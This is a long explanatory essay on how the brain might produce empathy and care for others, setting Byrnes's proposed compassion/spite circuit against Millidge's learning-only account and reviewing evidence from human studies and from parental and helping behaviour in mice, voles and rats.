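The least developed part of the proposal is how the brain decides who is a friend. Byrnes suggests that the setting for a person gradually moves towards "friend" if that person is around when good things happen, such as when they provide food to someone hungry. For a small child, that person is usually a relative, so this rule could direct sympathy towards family without any gene identifying them. However, he expects many other inherited circuits to affect the setting, and he thinks love has a separate circuit. The compassion / spite circuit may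 therefore explain why Nadia minds that Tom is hurt but leave much of what ties a parent to a child unexplained.

Byrnes guesses that "friend" and "enemy" correspond to two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, because the hypothalamus handles hunger and fullness that way. If so, nobody should feel friendly and hostile towards the same person at the same instant. A reader offered apparent counterexamples, including compassion for a wounded enemy soldier. Byrnes replied that the friend-or-enemy setting can flip within a second or two as attention moves from one aspect of a person to another. On this view, a soldier could alternate quickly between seeing the wounded man as an enemy and seeing him as someone in pain.

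The multiplication also matters for the fine-tuning hypothesis, because halving A only weakens sympathy, while changing the sign of F turns it into spite. So the circuit needs the right arrangement of parts, including a gate that opens at the right moment and predictors that stop learning at the right times, but its strength could probably vary quite a lot. Byrnes thinks it does vary, and he attributes many personality differences to how strong people's innate drives are. He has not worked out how weak the circuit could get before adults stopped caring about anyone.

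### Why the thought of an absent friend keeps its force

In the evening, Nadia's thought that Tom is in pain resembles what she saw in the afternoon. A brain can use that resemblance at two points, and Byrnes argues that only one gives lasting results.

Suppose first that it generalises only after the reward signal. The negative reward in the afternoon taught Nadia's brain that Tom being in pain is bad. The thought in the evening is similar, so it seems bad too. But no negative reward follows, because the inherited circuit responds only to what she can see and hear. After enough evenings like this, her brain would learn to distinguish seeing Tom in pain from merely knowing about it, and only seeing it would still bother her. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes makes the same point about a large spider. If a brain worked like this, a person could stop being bothered by a spider in the room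 by closing her eyes.

Now suppose the brain generalises before the reward signal. The predictors respond to the evening thought much as they did to the sight of Tom, and their output goes into the reward circuit. The circuit sends a new negative reward, which confirms what Nadia learned in the afternoon, so she doesn't unlearn it. She still wants Tom to recover, rather than to get a reward signal. But Byrnes thinks a desire lasts only if it keeps matching the rewards a person gets, so without these signals her concern for absent friends would fade.

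The predictors must also not unlearn the connection. The pain predictor keeps it because it doesn't learn while Nadia's attention is away from her own body. The predictor for the social attention reflex has some protection because its prediction triggers the reflex it predicts, which leaves little error to correct. This protection can't be complete, because then fears would never wear off. One reader suggested that someone who saw no human faces for months might lose the connection and become a psychopath. Byrnes replied that his theory makes no firm prediction about this, because the change might take far longer than months. Adults can still understand decades-old memories, so learned concepts seem fairly stable.

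Nadia could escape the bad feeling more easily by thinking about something else. Byrnes believes that people often do this, and that we need to explain why they ever keep paying attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that anxious thoughts are hard to push away, that love and a general drive to think about people keep their attention on the friend, and that people enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate. If he is right, sympathy reliably leads to helping only when other drives support it.

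### Four kinds of reward from one circuit

Byrnes sorts the circuit's rewards by whether the other person counts as a friend or an enemy, and by whether that person is thinking about you.

| | The other person is not thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy: you want them to be happy | Approval: you want them to be pleased with you |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude: you want them to suffer | Provocation: you want to pick a fight with them |

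A single circuit sends reward on all four of these kinds of occasion. When Tom hurt his fingers, he was not thinking about Nadia, so her reaction was sympathy. When she brings the ice, he looks up at her and smiles. Her circuit responds to his pleasure as before, but this time he is pleased with her. The reward strengthens the thoughts she is having then, including thoughts about how she seems to him. After many such moments, she wants Tom to be glad to see her.

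Byrnes thinks approval becomes a strong motive because the reflex's strongest triggers, such as eye contact or a person walking up and saying hello, tend to occur when the other person is thinking about you. In 2024 he relied on an inherited detector for eye contact, along with other detectors for being the object of someone's attention. In 2026 he relies mostly on the observation that being looked at or spoken to triggers the reflex repeatedly, perhaps once a second. The later version is easier to accept because it assumes fewer specialized mechanisms.

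He gives several reasons to think the wish to be liked is innate. Children want admiration from a very young age, even when it gets them nothing. Adults would be more excited to hear that Tom Hanks thinks highly of them than that an obscure official does, even if the official could do more for them. The wish also varies a lot between people, as innate traits like sensitivity to pain do, whereas nearly everyone learns useful tricks like scratching an itch with a fingernail. These reasons are suggestive, but children also learn early that pleased adults are generous, and a habit learned that early could look innate.

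Byrnes used to think that people want someone's approval in proportion to how much they like or admire that person. He now thinks it depends on how much seems to be at stake, so the approval of a boss they only mildly admire can still matter a great deal. In June 2026 he added a note to *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, which contains his older account, advising people to skip it.

### From approval to following norms

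In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes uses approval to explain why people follow norms. If Nadia's friends admire honesty, they react well when she is honest. She can also get a little reward by imagining their reaction, because the predictors respond to imagined people too. Byrnes thinks most people do this constantly, perhaps 10,000 times a day, usually without noticing, and that the feeling is sometimes called pride.

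This could explain why people follow norms when nobody is watching. Nadia may be sure that Tom will never find out about a lie, but imagining him finding out would still produce a faint negative reward. Byrnes compares this to the unease of sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. He claims only that the effect exists, at least in the short term, and says it may be very small.

The circuit doesn't determine which norms people follow. It could lead someone to value honesty or baggy jeans, depending on whom she looks up to. Thirteen-year-olds, for example, copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. The norms would therefore have to come from culture, and the circuit would help pass them on. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* similarly argues that approval and disapproval have served as reinforcement and punishment since early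 in human history, and so help to transmit norms.

Other researchers think that people have a dedicated norm system. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes it as a set of psychological mechanisms for learning the rules of one's community, obeying them, and punishing people who break them. Byrnes's account needs fewer mechanisms, but it has more trouble explaining punishment. A reader pointed out that punishing a liar wins approval only if others already take it as a sign that the punisher values honesty. If nobody had ever punished anyone for breaking a norm, nobody would expect approval for doing it, so the wish for approval could not have started the practice.

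Byrnes replied that people first get angry for ordinary reasons, as when one sister wants pizza and the other might spoil her evening by pushing for sushi. Everyone learns from such cases that people get angry at those who do things they dislike. Getting angry at a liar then shows that one dislikes lying, which can win approval from anyone who admires honesty. The reader found this plausible but wanted to know how a person who gets in one's way comes to count as an enemy. That depends on the friend-or-enemy setting, which Byrnes has not worked out.

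The wish for approval also leads to prosocial values less directly than sympathy does. If Nadia wants Tom to be pleased with her, she will often help him, but she may also flatter him or hide her mistakes from him. Byrnes lists sycophancy, lying and competing for credit among the effects of this wish. In this theory, psychological altruism comes mainly from sympathy.

### How sure Byrnes is, and what would count against the circuit

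Byrnes regards the two-part brain, the inherited detectors and the predictors as rock-solid. He feels "pretty good" about the control of attention and the brief reading of other people's feelings. He calls the compassion / spite circuit much more speculative and says that it is oversimplified at best. The assessment in Asterisk, which is sympathetic to his approach, is that the theory is far from validated in its details. Most of the neuron groups are conjectural:

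| Part of the circuit | Where Byrnes would look | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors for other humans | Superior colliculus for sight, inferior colliculus for sound | Known structures; he is not certain that the visual detectors are in the superior colliculus itself |
| Social attention reflex | Probably somewhere in the hypothalamus | Conjectural |
| Predictors that read others' feelings | Perhaps the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex | Conjectural; he says he doesn't know |
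| Friend-or-enemy setting | Two groups of neurons, probably in the medial hypothalamus | Conjectural; not yet known to science |
| Arousal | Locus coeruleus, about 30,000 neurons in humans | Known structure; its role in sympathy is conjectural |

Researchers could look for the social attention reflex by finding a face detector in the brainstem and studying each group of neurons it sends signals to. The theory would be in doubt if none of these groups also responded to voices and touch and shifted attention away from the body, or if the neurons for "friend" and "enemy" were strongly active at the same time.

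The theory also implies that social instincts can respond directly only to what another person seems to feel, not to what they see or think. The steering part has its own signals for pain and fear, so a prediction of either can affect it, but it has no signal for, say, looking at a saxophone. An inherited reaction to what other people see or believe, regardless of how they feel, would count against the theory.

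Evidence from behaviour is harder to use. If one circuit produces both sympathy and the wish for approval, people with more of one should tend to have more of the other, but Byrnes has the impression that the two vary somewhat independently. He attributes this to differences in what triggers the circuit. Someone who barely reacts to a distant voice but reacts strongly to eye contact will get most of her training when others are thinking about her, so she will care more about approval. He suggests that many autistic people show the reverse pattern, because they notice distant people readily but find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it. He also predicts that people with low arousal will tend to care more about status relative to compassion, but he hasn't checked this and doesn't consider it a strong prediction.

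Arousal causes a similar difficulty. Byrnes thinks that sociopaths have low arousal, which would weaken both sympathy and the wish for approval while leaving hunger at normal strength. But when a reader reported having almost no concern for others and acute sensitivity to their opinions, Byrnes suggested that the reader might feel concern without noticing it, or might have found sympathy so painful that they learned to avoid it. So the theory can attribute a lack of sympathy to a circuit that is too weak or to one that is too strong. To tell these apart, someone would have to measure the reaction early in life, before the person learned to avoid it.

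Byrnes doubts that psychological experiments could settle much. If people with stage fright looked at the audience's eyes more than others did, he could say that eye contact causes stage fright, and if they looked less, he could say they were avoiding eye contact. He would be mildly surprised if arousal did not jump at the moment of eye contact, but probably not enough to change his mind about anything important. The theory's fit with everyday experience is therefore weak evidence for it.

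Byrnes puts more hope in tracing neurons and in a complete wiring map of the mouse brain, which he thinks is years rather than decades away. Even that might not settle the question for humans. Rats sometimes free trapped companions, but he points out that they might do it because they find a happy squeak rewarding in itself, without reading the other rat's feelings.

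## Whether empathy arises from learning alone

Byrnes's circuit has several parts that evolution would have had to supply. A simpler explanation might be that Nadia minds about Tom's crushed fingers because her brain has learned that being hurt is bad and doesn't distinguish sharply between her injuries and his. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Beren Millidge (2023) argues that basic empathy arises this way, as a side effect of how mammals learn. Evolution could then strengthen or suppress empathy, but would not have had to supply it. Millidge calls the argument "pretty speculative".

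### How one's own pain could make another's feel bad

A world-model can represent an enormous number of situations, but the inherited reward circuitry sends only a few kinds of signal. Nobody lives long enough to experience every situation, and planning requires reward estimates for situations that haven't happened yet. So the brain has to learn a predictor that estimates reward from the world-model's representation of a situation. Such a predictor gives similar estimates for similar representations.

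"I am hurt" and "she is hurt" are similar inputs because both involve the concept of being hurt. A predictor that has learned only from Nadia's own injuries will therefore predict something bad when she thinks about a friend's injury. The thought feels bad and she prefers plans that would help the friend, which doesn't require an inherited circuit that responds to other people's pain.

A brain could avoid this by keeping one concept of pain for its owner and another for everyone else. Millidge thinks this would be wasteful, because duplicating every concept would take at least twice the storage and twice the experience. He thinks shared concepts also explain mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal does something and when it watches another animal do it.

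He extends the argument to reflexes. A separate predictor, mainly in the amygdala, learns when to flinch and also responds to pain-like features in thoughts about other people. That would explain why people wince when someone else gets hit. He doesn't think understanding other people is enough for empathy. Any good world-model will represent what others think and feel, since this helps to predict what they do, but a mind could do this perfectly without caring about them.

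If Millidge is right, empathy should increase with similarity, and all mammals should have some. He cites evidence that people empathise more with their own group and with species more closely related to humans. Elephants and dolphins nurse injured companions that aren't relatives, and rats give up food to spare another rat a shock. But an evolved circuit could explain these observations about as well. Kin selection favours caring more about relatives, and all mammals feed their young, so they could all have a circuit for care.

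A study of Israeli Jewish and Palestinian Arab adolescents gives his view more support. Their brains at first responded empathically to people on both sides, then suppressed the response to the other side. Spillover predicts an automatic response first and learned distinctions later, but a fast inherited circuit could produce the same order.

### Tofu, feta and somebody else's dinner

In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Byrnes replied by comparing two foods. Tofu and feta look alike, and you can pick up both with a fork, but nobody likes feta because they like tofu. Once people have tasted both, they form separate opinions of them. A person's own tofu dinner and her friend Ahmed's are also similar in some ways, but only hers fills her up. Sane adults don't confuse the two dinners, so her brain must represent them differently enough for a reward predictor to distinguish them.

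Byrnes accepts that good feelings about one thing sometimes spill over to similar things at first. A child who loves tofu may feel good about feta until she tries it, and a baby who likes hugs may briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one. He expects learning to remove this spillover almost immediately.

The extra storage required doesn't prevent this. A very simple learner could represent what happens and whom it happens to, and predict reward by adding a weight for each. Eating chocolate gives it a reward of 1. If its only experience is of eating chocolate itself, it might split the credit equally, with 0.5 for eating chocolate and 0.5 for "me". When it sees Maya eat chocolate, it then predicts 0.5, which is Millidge's spillover. With enough experience of both cases, the weights can settle at 1/3 for eating chocolate, 2/3 for "me" and −1/3 for "Maya". The predictions are then 1 for its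 own chocolate and 0 for hers. The learner still has a single concept of eating chocolate, and needs only one extra weight, for "Maya", to correct the error.

### How quickly the false prediction would fade

A standard learning rule gives a rough idea of the speed:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the predicted reward, r is the reward that actually arrives, and α is the learning rate, which sets how much of the error the learner corrects each time. Suppose that watching Maya eat starts with a spillover of V = 0.5, that no reward follows (r = 0), and that α = 0.1. After one experience, V is 0.5 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.45. After two it is 0.405. Each experience multiplies V by 0.9, so after n experiences:

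V = 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ

V falls to about 0.055 after 21 experiences and to about 0.049 after 22, which is less than a tenth of its starting value. A child who watches her family eat three times a day would reach that point in about a week. The calculation is the same for pain, except that V starts at −0.5 and rises towards zero.

These numbers are only illustrative, and a brain's learning rule is surely more complicated. But a slower learning rate only delays the result. With α = 0.01, V falls below 0.05 after 230 experiences, and most people see their relatives happy or upset far more often than that. For spillover to explain why adults care about each other, something has to stop this correction or replace the missing reward.

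### Why some of the feeling might last

Byrnes had already raised this problem in the discussion of Millidge's essay, and Millidge partly agreed. He thought people do lose a lot of empathy with age and experience, and get used to seeing suffering. Doctors may be an example. In *Empathy is not in our genes*, Cecilia Heyes (2018) cites a study in which physicians' brains responded less than other people's to the sight of pain, a difference that appeared within about a tenth of a second. She also cites evidence that medical training reduces empathy.

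Byrnes attributed this mostly to people avoiding unpleasant thoughts. Millidge answered that people also get used to other people's pleasure, which they would have no reason to avoid. That is a good answer if shared pleasure does fade, but he offered no measurements of this.

Empathy doesn't always fade, since most people still care about their families after decades of seeing them happy and upset. Millidge suggested that in such cases another part of the brain might check whether the person is a friend or an enemy and then send real reward or punishment. This mechanism could sustain empathy indefinitely, but it closely resembles the circuit that Byrnes proposes. If the brain needs this mechanism, empathy doesn't arise from learning alone.

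Flinching may be different. If a flash in the corner of his eye had a 2% chance of preceding a punch in the stomach, Byrnes would happily tense up every time, since avoiding one serious injury is worth about 50 needless flinches. A sensible brain would therefore learn very little from each false alarm, so the habit of wincing at other people's injuries could last for years. But getting Tom some ice is a choice, and Byrnes expects the brain to make much finer distinctions when choosing what to do, because he guesses that it uses 10,000 times as many neurons to judge whether a thought is good or bad as to judge whether to cringe.

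In the discussion of Byrnes's reply, Jan Kulveit suggested that lasting empathy could also come from predicting other people. The easiest way to predict someone may be to simulate them with one's own brain, which could bring along some of their feelings. People need to predict each other all their lives, so they would keep doing this. Byrnes agreed that such simulation is common but not that it makes people kind. Another participant gave an example of simulating someone's dismay and enjoying it, describing how they won a strategy game at the last minute, pictured the opponent's reaction and chuckled with glee.

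### Depending on other people in childhood

The unlearning calculation assumes that nothing good follows when someone else is happy, which is often false for a small child. One participant in the discussion of Byrnes's reply proposed that in a very social species with helpless young, other people's welfare predicts one's own, so a child could learn to value it without any extra circuit. If a father's good mood leads to a reward of 1 for his daughter 40% of the time, the learning rule keeps V near 0.4.

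Byrnes objected that a child's situation changes as the child grows up, and behaviour changes with it. As a boy he wasn't allowed to drive, and driving would have been dangerous, but as an adult he didn't feel that driving was bad. In the example, if the daughter's rewards stop when she leaves home, V falls from 0.4 to below 0.05 after 20 occasions. Byrnes added that adolescents are notorious for not caring how their parents feel, even while they still depend on them.

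The participant replied that the rewards don't stop. People in almost every setting respond well to kindness, so an adult who expects kindness to bring something good is usually right. This reasonably explains why people are pleasant to their neighbours, but it explains less well why a man spends years nursing a mother who no longer recognises him. His concern could still be psychological altruism, even if his own rewards trained it long ago, but the proposal doesn't explain why it lasts. The participant also accepted that the right surroundings probably depend on innate drives, such as finding smiles rewarding.

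Matthew Barnett, another participant, thought that moral principles develop in a similar way. In his view, people learn that they rarely benefit from hurting others, and they come to see it as wrong. Byrnes pointed out that using a bookmark is also nearly always a good idea, but nobody feels guilty about losing their place. Barnett then suggested that people moralise the behaviour they are taught to moralise, which makes culture a large part of the explanation.

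### Training people to care

*Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* (2025), by Yi Zhang, Leor Hackel and colleagues, reports four online experiments testing whether people can learn to value someone's happiness because it predicts their own rewards. The experiments involved 1,500 American adults. According to Wachtel's *How the Brain Learns to Care*, participants watched a cartoon character have good and bad experiences, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bike. After each scene, they saw a number go up or down to show their own gain or loss. Some participants gained when the character was happy, while for others the gains and losses did not match the character's feelings.

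Participants who had gained from the character's happiness later reported more empathy in new scenes, even without rewards. In the last experiment, participants chose gift cards for the character, and sometimes choosing the card the character wanted meant losing points. Those who had gained from the character's happiness were more likely to choose it anyway, or hesitated longer before choosing another.

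These results suggest that people can attach reward to the abstract idea of someone being happy, not just to a particular smile. If so, genes would not need to locate that idea in advance. But the participants learned from a real connection between the character's happiness and their own gains. This supports the childhood proposal more than Millidge's, in which the feeling spills over without one. The experiments also can't show that concern outlasts its rewards by years, and the participants were adults who already had whatever social circuits people inherit.

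Heyes gives learning an even larger role. She argues that people learn to catch each other's emotions through ordinary association. A baby hears crying while it is distressed, so the sound of crying comes to trigger distress. It can't see its own face, but adults often imitate its expressions, so it can learn to associate the sight of an expression with the feeling. In the studies she cites, Western babies spend about 65% of their waking hours face to face with caregivers. Matching expressions occur about once a minute, and in 79% of these matches the adult is copying the baby.

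Newborns cry when they hear other newborns cry, which people often cite as evidence of innate empathy. But they cry less at the cries of older babies, and some evidence suggests that they cry most at recordings of themselves. Heyes would expect this if they had learned the association from their own crying. Similarly, only rats and mice that have had shocks themselves freeze when they see another animal get a shock.

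People can also unlearn what they learn this way. In a 1982 experiment that Heyes describes, researchers paired another person's distress with something pleasant for the observer, and the other person's pleasure with something unpleasant. After 16 trials, observers' bodily responses and facial expressions showed indifference, or even reactions the researchers called "envious" and "sadistic". This is as fast as the correction Byrnes expects, though opposite rewards have a stronger effect on learning than no reward. Outside a laboratory, people in the same family or football crowd keep reacting to the same events together, which would renew the association. But people can catch an emotion without wanting to help. In Heyes's model, slower and more deliberate processes determine whether someone helps, walks away or does harm.

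### Overlap between self and other in the brain

Adults' brains seem to represent their own pain and other people's in similar ways. *Lonelier people feel less empathic despite intact neural empathy responses* (2026) found that 54 people had similar patterns of activity when they felt pain and when they observed it in others, in the anterior insula and the cingulate cortex, two regions that respond to pain. Lonelier participants had these responses too but felt less empathy, so the overlap alone doesn't determine how much empathy someone feels. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* (2025) describes two challenges to the idea that the brain represents both kinds of pain alike. The shared activity may reflect general arousal or unpleasantness rather than pain, or it may be two distinct patterns in the same region.

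Drugs can test whether people's response to another person's pain depends on their response to their own. In *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) gave 35 people naltrexone, which blocks the body's natural painkillers, and a placebo on another day. On naltrexone, participants rated their own pain from shocks lower, the opposite of what the researchers expected, and found it less unpleasant to watch someone else get shocked. Their estimates of how much the shocks hurt the other person did not change significantly.

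The surprising direction and small sample call for caution, but the two feelings moved together while the estimates did not. So the overlap in adults seems to include how bad the pain feels, not just the idea of pain, though it doesn't appear to be very detailed. *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain* (2021) reports that a placebo gel on 45 participants' right hands did not specifically reduce their empathy for pain in other people's right hands. Spillover that had survived could explain the naltrexone result, but so could Byrnes's circuit, whose predictor learns from a person's own pain.

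A few people are born unable to feel pain. According to *Walking a fine line*, Danziger and colleagues found that these people's insula and cingulate cortex still respond when they see others in pain. This counts against any theory in which sympathy with pain comes only from one's own pain, including Byrnes's. But *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* notes that these people also used additional prefrontal regions, and may have worked out more deliberately what others were feeling. They have presumably also felt fear and sadness, so their sympathy could come from those feelings instead.

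### Simulated agents that can read a partner's need

Computer simulations can remove any inherited concern for others and see whether it develops. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, built a learner that could eat food or give it to a trapped partner. It got reward for keeping its own energy near a target. When it could also observe the partner's energy, it still didn't learn to share. The researchers then made its internal need, D, depend on both animals' needs:

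D = D(self) + 0.5 × D(partner)

The learner was rewarded for reducing D, and it now fed its partner. In one version, it had to infer the partner's energy from an outward expression, using a decoder it had trained on its own expressions. The pair survived about 350 steps when the learner used the inferred energy only as information, and more than 2,100 when it also affected the learner's reward.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, had each agent learn a model of its own reward and use it to estimate others' rewards from what happened to them. This is a deliberate version of what Millidge thinks brains do by accident. In a game where someone has to clean a river so that apples grow for everyone, the estimates were good enough to support cooperation, but the researchers had to add a separate preference about how the others were doing. *Empathy Modeling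 in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) likewise found that agents who could predict each other did not cooperate until the researchers made them value each other's outcomes.

None of these simulations fairly tests Millidge's theory. Yoshida and Man's learner, for example, received its partner's state through a separate input, so it had little opportunity to confuse the partner's hunger with its own. A better test would give a learner one set of concepts for itself and others, let spillover develop, and measure how long it lasted. According to the unlearning calculation, the spillover would soon disappear.

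### What evolution would still have to add

Byrnes accepts that brains use many of the same neurons for "I am happy" and "Ahmed is happy". He thinks this overlap lasts because a shared concept stays useful even after the reward predictor has learned to tell the two cases apart. He also thinks evolved social circuits may use the overlap, as the circuit he proposes does. Millidge also allows for an extra mechanism, so the two mostly agree about the overlap and disagree mainly about how much empathy it produces without further evolved mechanisms.

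Present evidence favors Byrnes in that disagreement. Spillover can explain a baby's first reaction to someone else's hug, and perhaps an adult's wince, but not decades of concern for a sister. Still, if learning supplies the concepts, evolution only had to add a way to keep the learned response from fading, either by blocking the correction or by sending real reward when someone else is better off. That is a smaller change than building empathy from nothing, though it could still require precise settings.

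## Evidence that parental care and helping depend on reward systems

Byrnes and Millidge both allow for an inherited mechanism that sustains concern for others, but neither can identify the neurons responsible in people. In mice, researchers can find neurons that produce parental care, kill or activate them, and see how the animals then treat pups. The evidence about help between adult animals is weaker, and the evidence about people is weaker still because most of it comes from brain scans of healthy volunteers.

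### Neurons that turn a mouse into a parent

Virgin female laboratory mice usually care for pups, while virgin males usually attack them. In *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour*, Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014) tested males at different times after mating. The males still attacked pups after 1–2 days and 10–12 days. After 17–20 days, just before the birth of their own pups, they had stopped attacking, and half of them behaved like fathers. By 25–27 days they all did. So a male doesn't need to recognise his own young, because having mated three weeks earlier and stayed with the female works as a proxy cue for fatherhood.

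Many of the neurons that became active during parenting in the medial preoptic area, a small region at the front of the hypothalamus, make a chemical messenger called galanin. A virus carrying a toxin gene killed about 60% of the region's galanin neurons on average. Of 14 mated males that lost more than half of these neurons, only 2 cared for pups three weeks after mating, compared with 9 of 12 control males. Virgin females with similar losses cared for pups much less, and some attacked them. The treated males moved around normally and fought other males as usual, but they mounted females less. Killing a different type of neuron in the same region did not affect parenting.

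Wu and colleagues then activated galanin neurons in virgin males. They gave the neurons a light-sensitive protein and switched on a light through an implanted fibre whenever a male's nose touched a pup. The males attacked in 18 of 19 trials without the light but in only 2 of 18 with it, when they often groomed the pups at length. Only six animals took part, but each was tested with and without the light, and the difference was large.

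Mice seem to inherit this circuit rather than learn it. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026) describes a preprint in which young mice abruptly began to care for pups between the 14th and 15th days of life, regardless of their earlier social experience. Their galanin neurons started responding to pups at the same time. Damage to the preoptic area also disrupts parental care in rats, sheep and marmosets. The marmoset evidence is the most relevant to humans because marmosets are primates.

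These results give mixed evidence about how precise the circuit has to be. Females that lost fewer than half of their galanin neurons were still maternal, so this part of the circuit tolerates a lot of damage. Mothers can also lose any one of their senses with little effect on their care, though losing two or more causes serious problems. But Jamieson and Kohl also describe neurons in the medial amygdala, which processes social smells, whose effect depends on how strongly researchers stimulate them. Weak stimulation makes male mice groom pups, and stronger stimulation can make the same males kill pups. Artificial stimulation may go beyond anything that happens naturally, but these findings suggest that care can survive some large changes to the circuit while other changes can turn it into violence.

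### Separate outputs for grooming and for motivation

The galanin neurons do different jobs. *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour* (Kohl, Babayan and colleagues, 2018) traced where they send their signals and found largely separate groups, each with its own destination. The researchers again used light to switch individual outputs on or off, in groups of about ten mice.

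| Destination | Effect of switching the output on | Effect of switching it off in virgin females |
|---|---|---|
| Periaqueductal grey, a midbrain area that helps control instinctive actions | More grooming of pups, and fewer attacks by virgin males | Less grooming |
| Ventral tegmental area, which contains many dopamine neurons | More climbing over a barrier to reach pups | Less climbing |
| Medial amygdala | Less fighting between males, and less sniffing of a male intruder by females | No clear effect on how they treated pups or intruders |

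The output to the ventral tegmental area matters most for the reward explanation because that area contains neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger and the best-known candidate for the brain's reward signal. Switching on this output made mice more eager to reach pups but did not make them treat the pups better. Virgin males climbed the barrier more often but still attacked the pups on the other side. Switching on the output that produced grooming had no effect on climbing.

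This complicates the idea that animals care for their young because care is rewarding. A mouse seems to have one inherited mechanism that draws it towards pups and another that produces the right actions once it reaches them, so it may not need to learn those actions through reward. Most human parental care, such as filling in a school application, is too varied to come from an inherited set of movements, so learning must play a much larger role.

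### What dopamine does when a mouse meets a pup

If dopamine acts as reward in parental care, it should affect how an animal treats pups later. The best evidence for this comes from virgin female mice learning to carry pups back to the nest. Jamieson and Kohl report that dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area were most active when the mice made contact with pups, and that this activity declined as the mice became more efficient at retrieving them. When researchers silenced the neurons only during contact, the mice were worse at retrieving pups afterwards.

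The decline is expected if dopamine signals the error in predicted reward, r − V, that drives learning, because this error shrinks as the mouse comes to expect the reward.

Other experiments show that mother rats need dopamine to care for their pups, but show less clearly that they need it for reward. Mothers retrieve and groom their pups less when researchers block dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, one of the main areas that receive dopamine signals. Dopamine also affects how much effort an animal makes, so the treated rats might just be less willing to make the effort of carrying pups. Female rats will press a lever to get access to pups, in some experiments more often than for cocaine. Pups are therefore a powerful incentive, but this doesn't show how they became one.

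It is also unclear how the preoptic area signals the presence of a pup to the dopamine neurons. Kohl and colleagues recorded from the galanin neurons that connect to the ventral tegmental area and found no significant change in activity during parenting, only a weak response in 4 of 12 mice as they entered the nest. A different group of neurons may carry the signal. *A prolactin-receptive neural circuit drives maternal interactions with pups in mice* (2026) identifies a connection between the same two areas that responds to the hormone prolactin and becomes active when mice interact with pups.

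Virgin rats find pups unpleasant at first, but after days of contact they start to retrieve, lick and crouch over them. This happens even in females without ovaries or a pituitary gland, so it doesn't require the hormones of pregnancy. Jamieson and Kohl describe signs that repeated contact weakens circuits for aversion and engages the dopamine system. This looks like a crude inherited reward combined with learning, but Jamieson and Kohl still consider how infant cues come to attract adults an important open question.

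### Voles that bond without the oxytocin receptor

Many popular accounts attribute love to a single hormone, oxytocin. Much of the evidence came from prairie voles, small rodents that form lasting pairs and raise their young together. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* describes earlier experiments in which infusing oxytocin into a female's brain made her prefer a particular male to a stranger, and a drug that blocked oxytocin prevented this preference. These results suggested that voles could not bond without oxytocin.

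Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, tested this by using gene editing to breed three lines of voles with no working oxytocin receptor. Each vole lived with a mate for a week and could then choose between that mate and a stranger, both tethered. In all three lines, males and females without the receptor spent more time huddling with their mates than with strangers, as normal voles do. They also spent as much time with their pups as normal voles did.

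In the two lines for which the researchers counted surviving pups, mothers without the oxytocin receptor did have fewer pups per litter alive at weaning, and the pups weighed less. Reduced milk release may explain this better than weaker attachment, because oxytocin triggers the release of milk.

The drugs may have had such different effects because they remove the signal suddenly from an adult brain, whereas these voles had developed without it, and something else may have taken over. Berendzen and colleagues found no increase in oxytocin or the closely related hormone vasopressin, but that rules out only the simplest kind of compensation. The drugs may also have affected receptors other than the intended one. *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment* concludes more narrowly that the receptor is "genetically dispensable" for forming a pair bond, which leaves open whether oxytocin contributes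 when it is present.

Oxytocin seems to contribute to parental care in mice, mostly at the start. According to Jamieson and Kohl, mice without oxytocin or its receptor take longer to begin caring for pups but are nearly normal once they have begun. By contrast, mice without prolactin receptors in the preoptic area produce milk but do not care for their pups. The vole result is a good reason to distrust explanations based on one molecule, and some evidence that several overlapping mechanisms support attachment. Given the prolactin finding, though, it would be a mistake to conclude that every part of the circuit has a backup.

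### Rats that free companions and feed them

Care for pups could have evolved through kin selection without making animals kind to other adults. In *Empathy and pro-social behavior in rats* (2011), Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues tested whether rats would free a trapped cagemate. They shut one rat in a narrow tube with a door that only a rat outside could open. Of 30 rats with a trapped cagemate, 23 learned to open the door, compared with 5 of 40 rats in control conditions such as an empty tube.

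In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (2014), the same group tested which rats a rat would free. White rats freed strangers of their own strain but not strangers of a black-hooded strain. After living with one black-hooded rat for two weeks, they freed black-hooded strangers too. White rats raised from birth with black-hooded rats freed black-hooded strangers but not white ones. Rats evidently learn which strains to help from the rats they live with, much as a chick learns which bird to follow, rather than inheriting the ability to recognize their own strain.

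The group's *Neural correlates of ingroup bias for prosociality in rats* (2021) links this selectivity to reward areas. Parts of the frontal and insular cortex were active regardless of the trapped rat's strain. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, however, was associated with helping and rose as rats approached a trapped member of their own group. This suggests that rats notice distress in strangers from either group but are motivated to help only their own. The evidence is correlational, because the study did not test whether switching off the nucleus accumbens would stop the helping.

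A rat that opens the door to free another rat also gets company. In *Desire for social contact, not empathy, may explain "rescue" behavior in rats*, Silberberg and colleagues (2014) argued from their own experiments that wanting company could be the whole motive. The 2014 results on strain don't rule this out, because rats may prefer company from a familiar strain.

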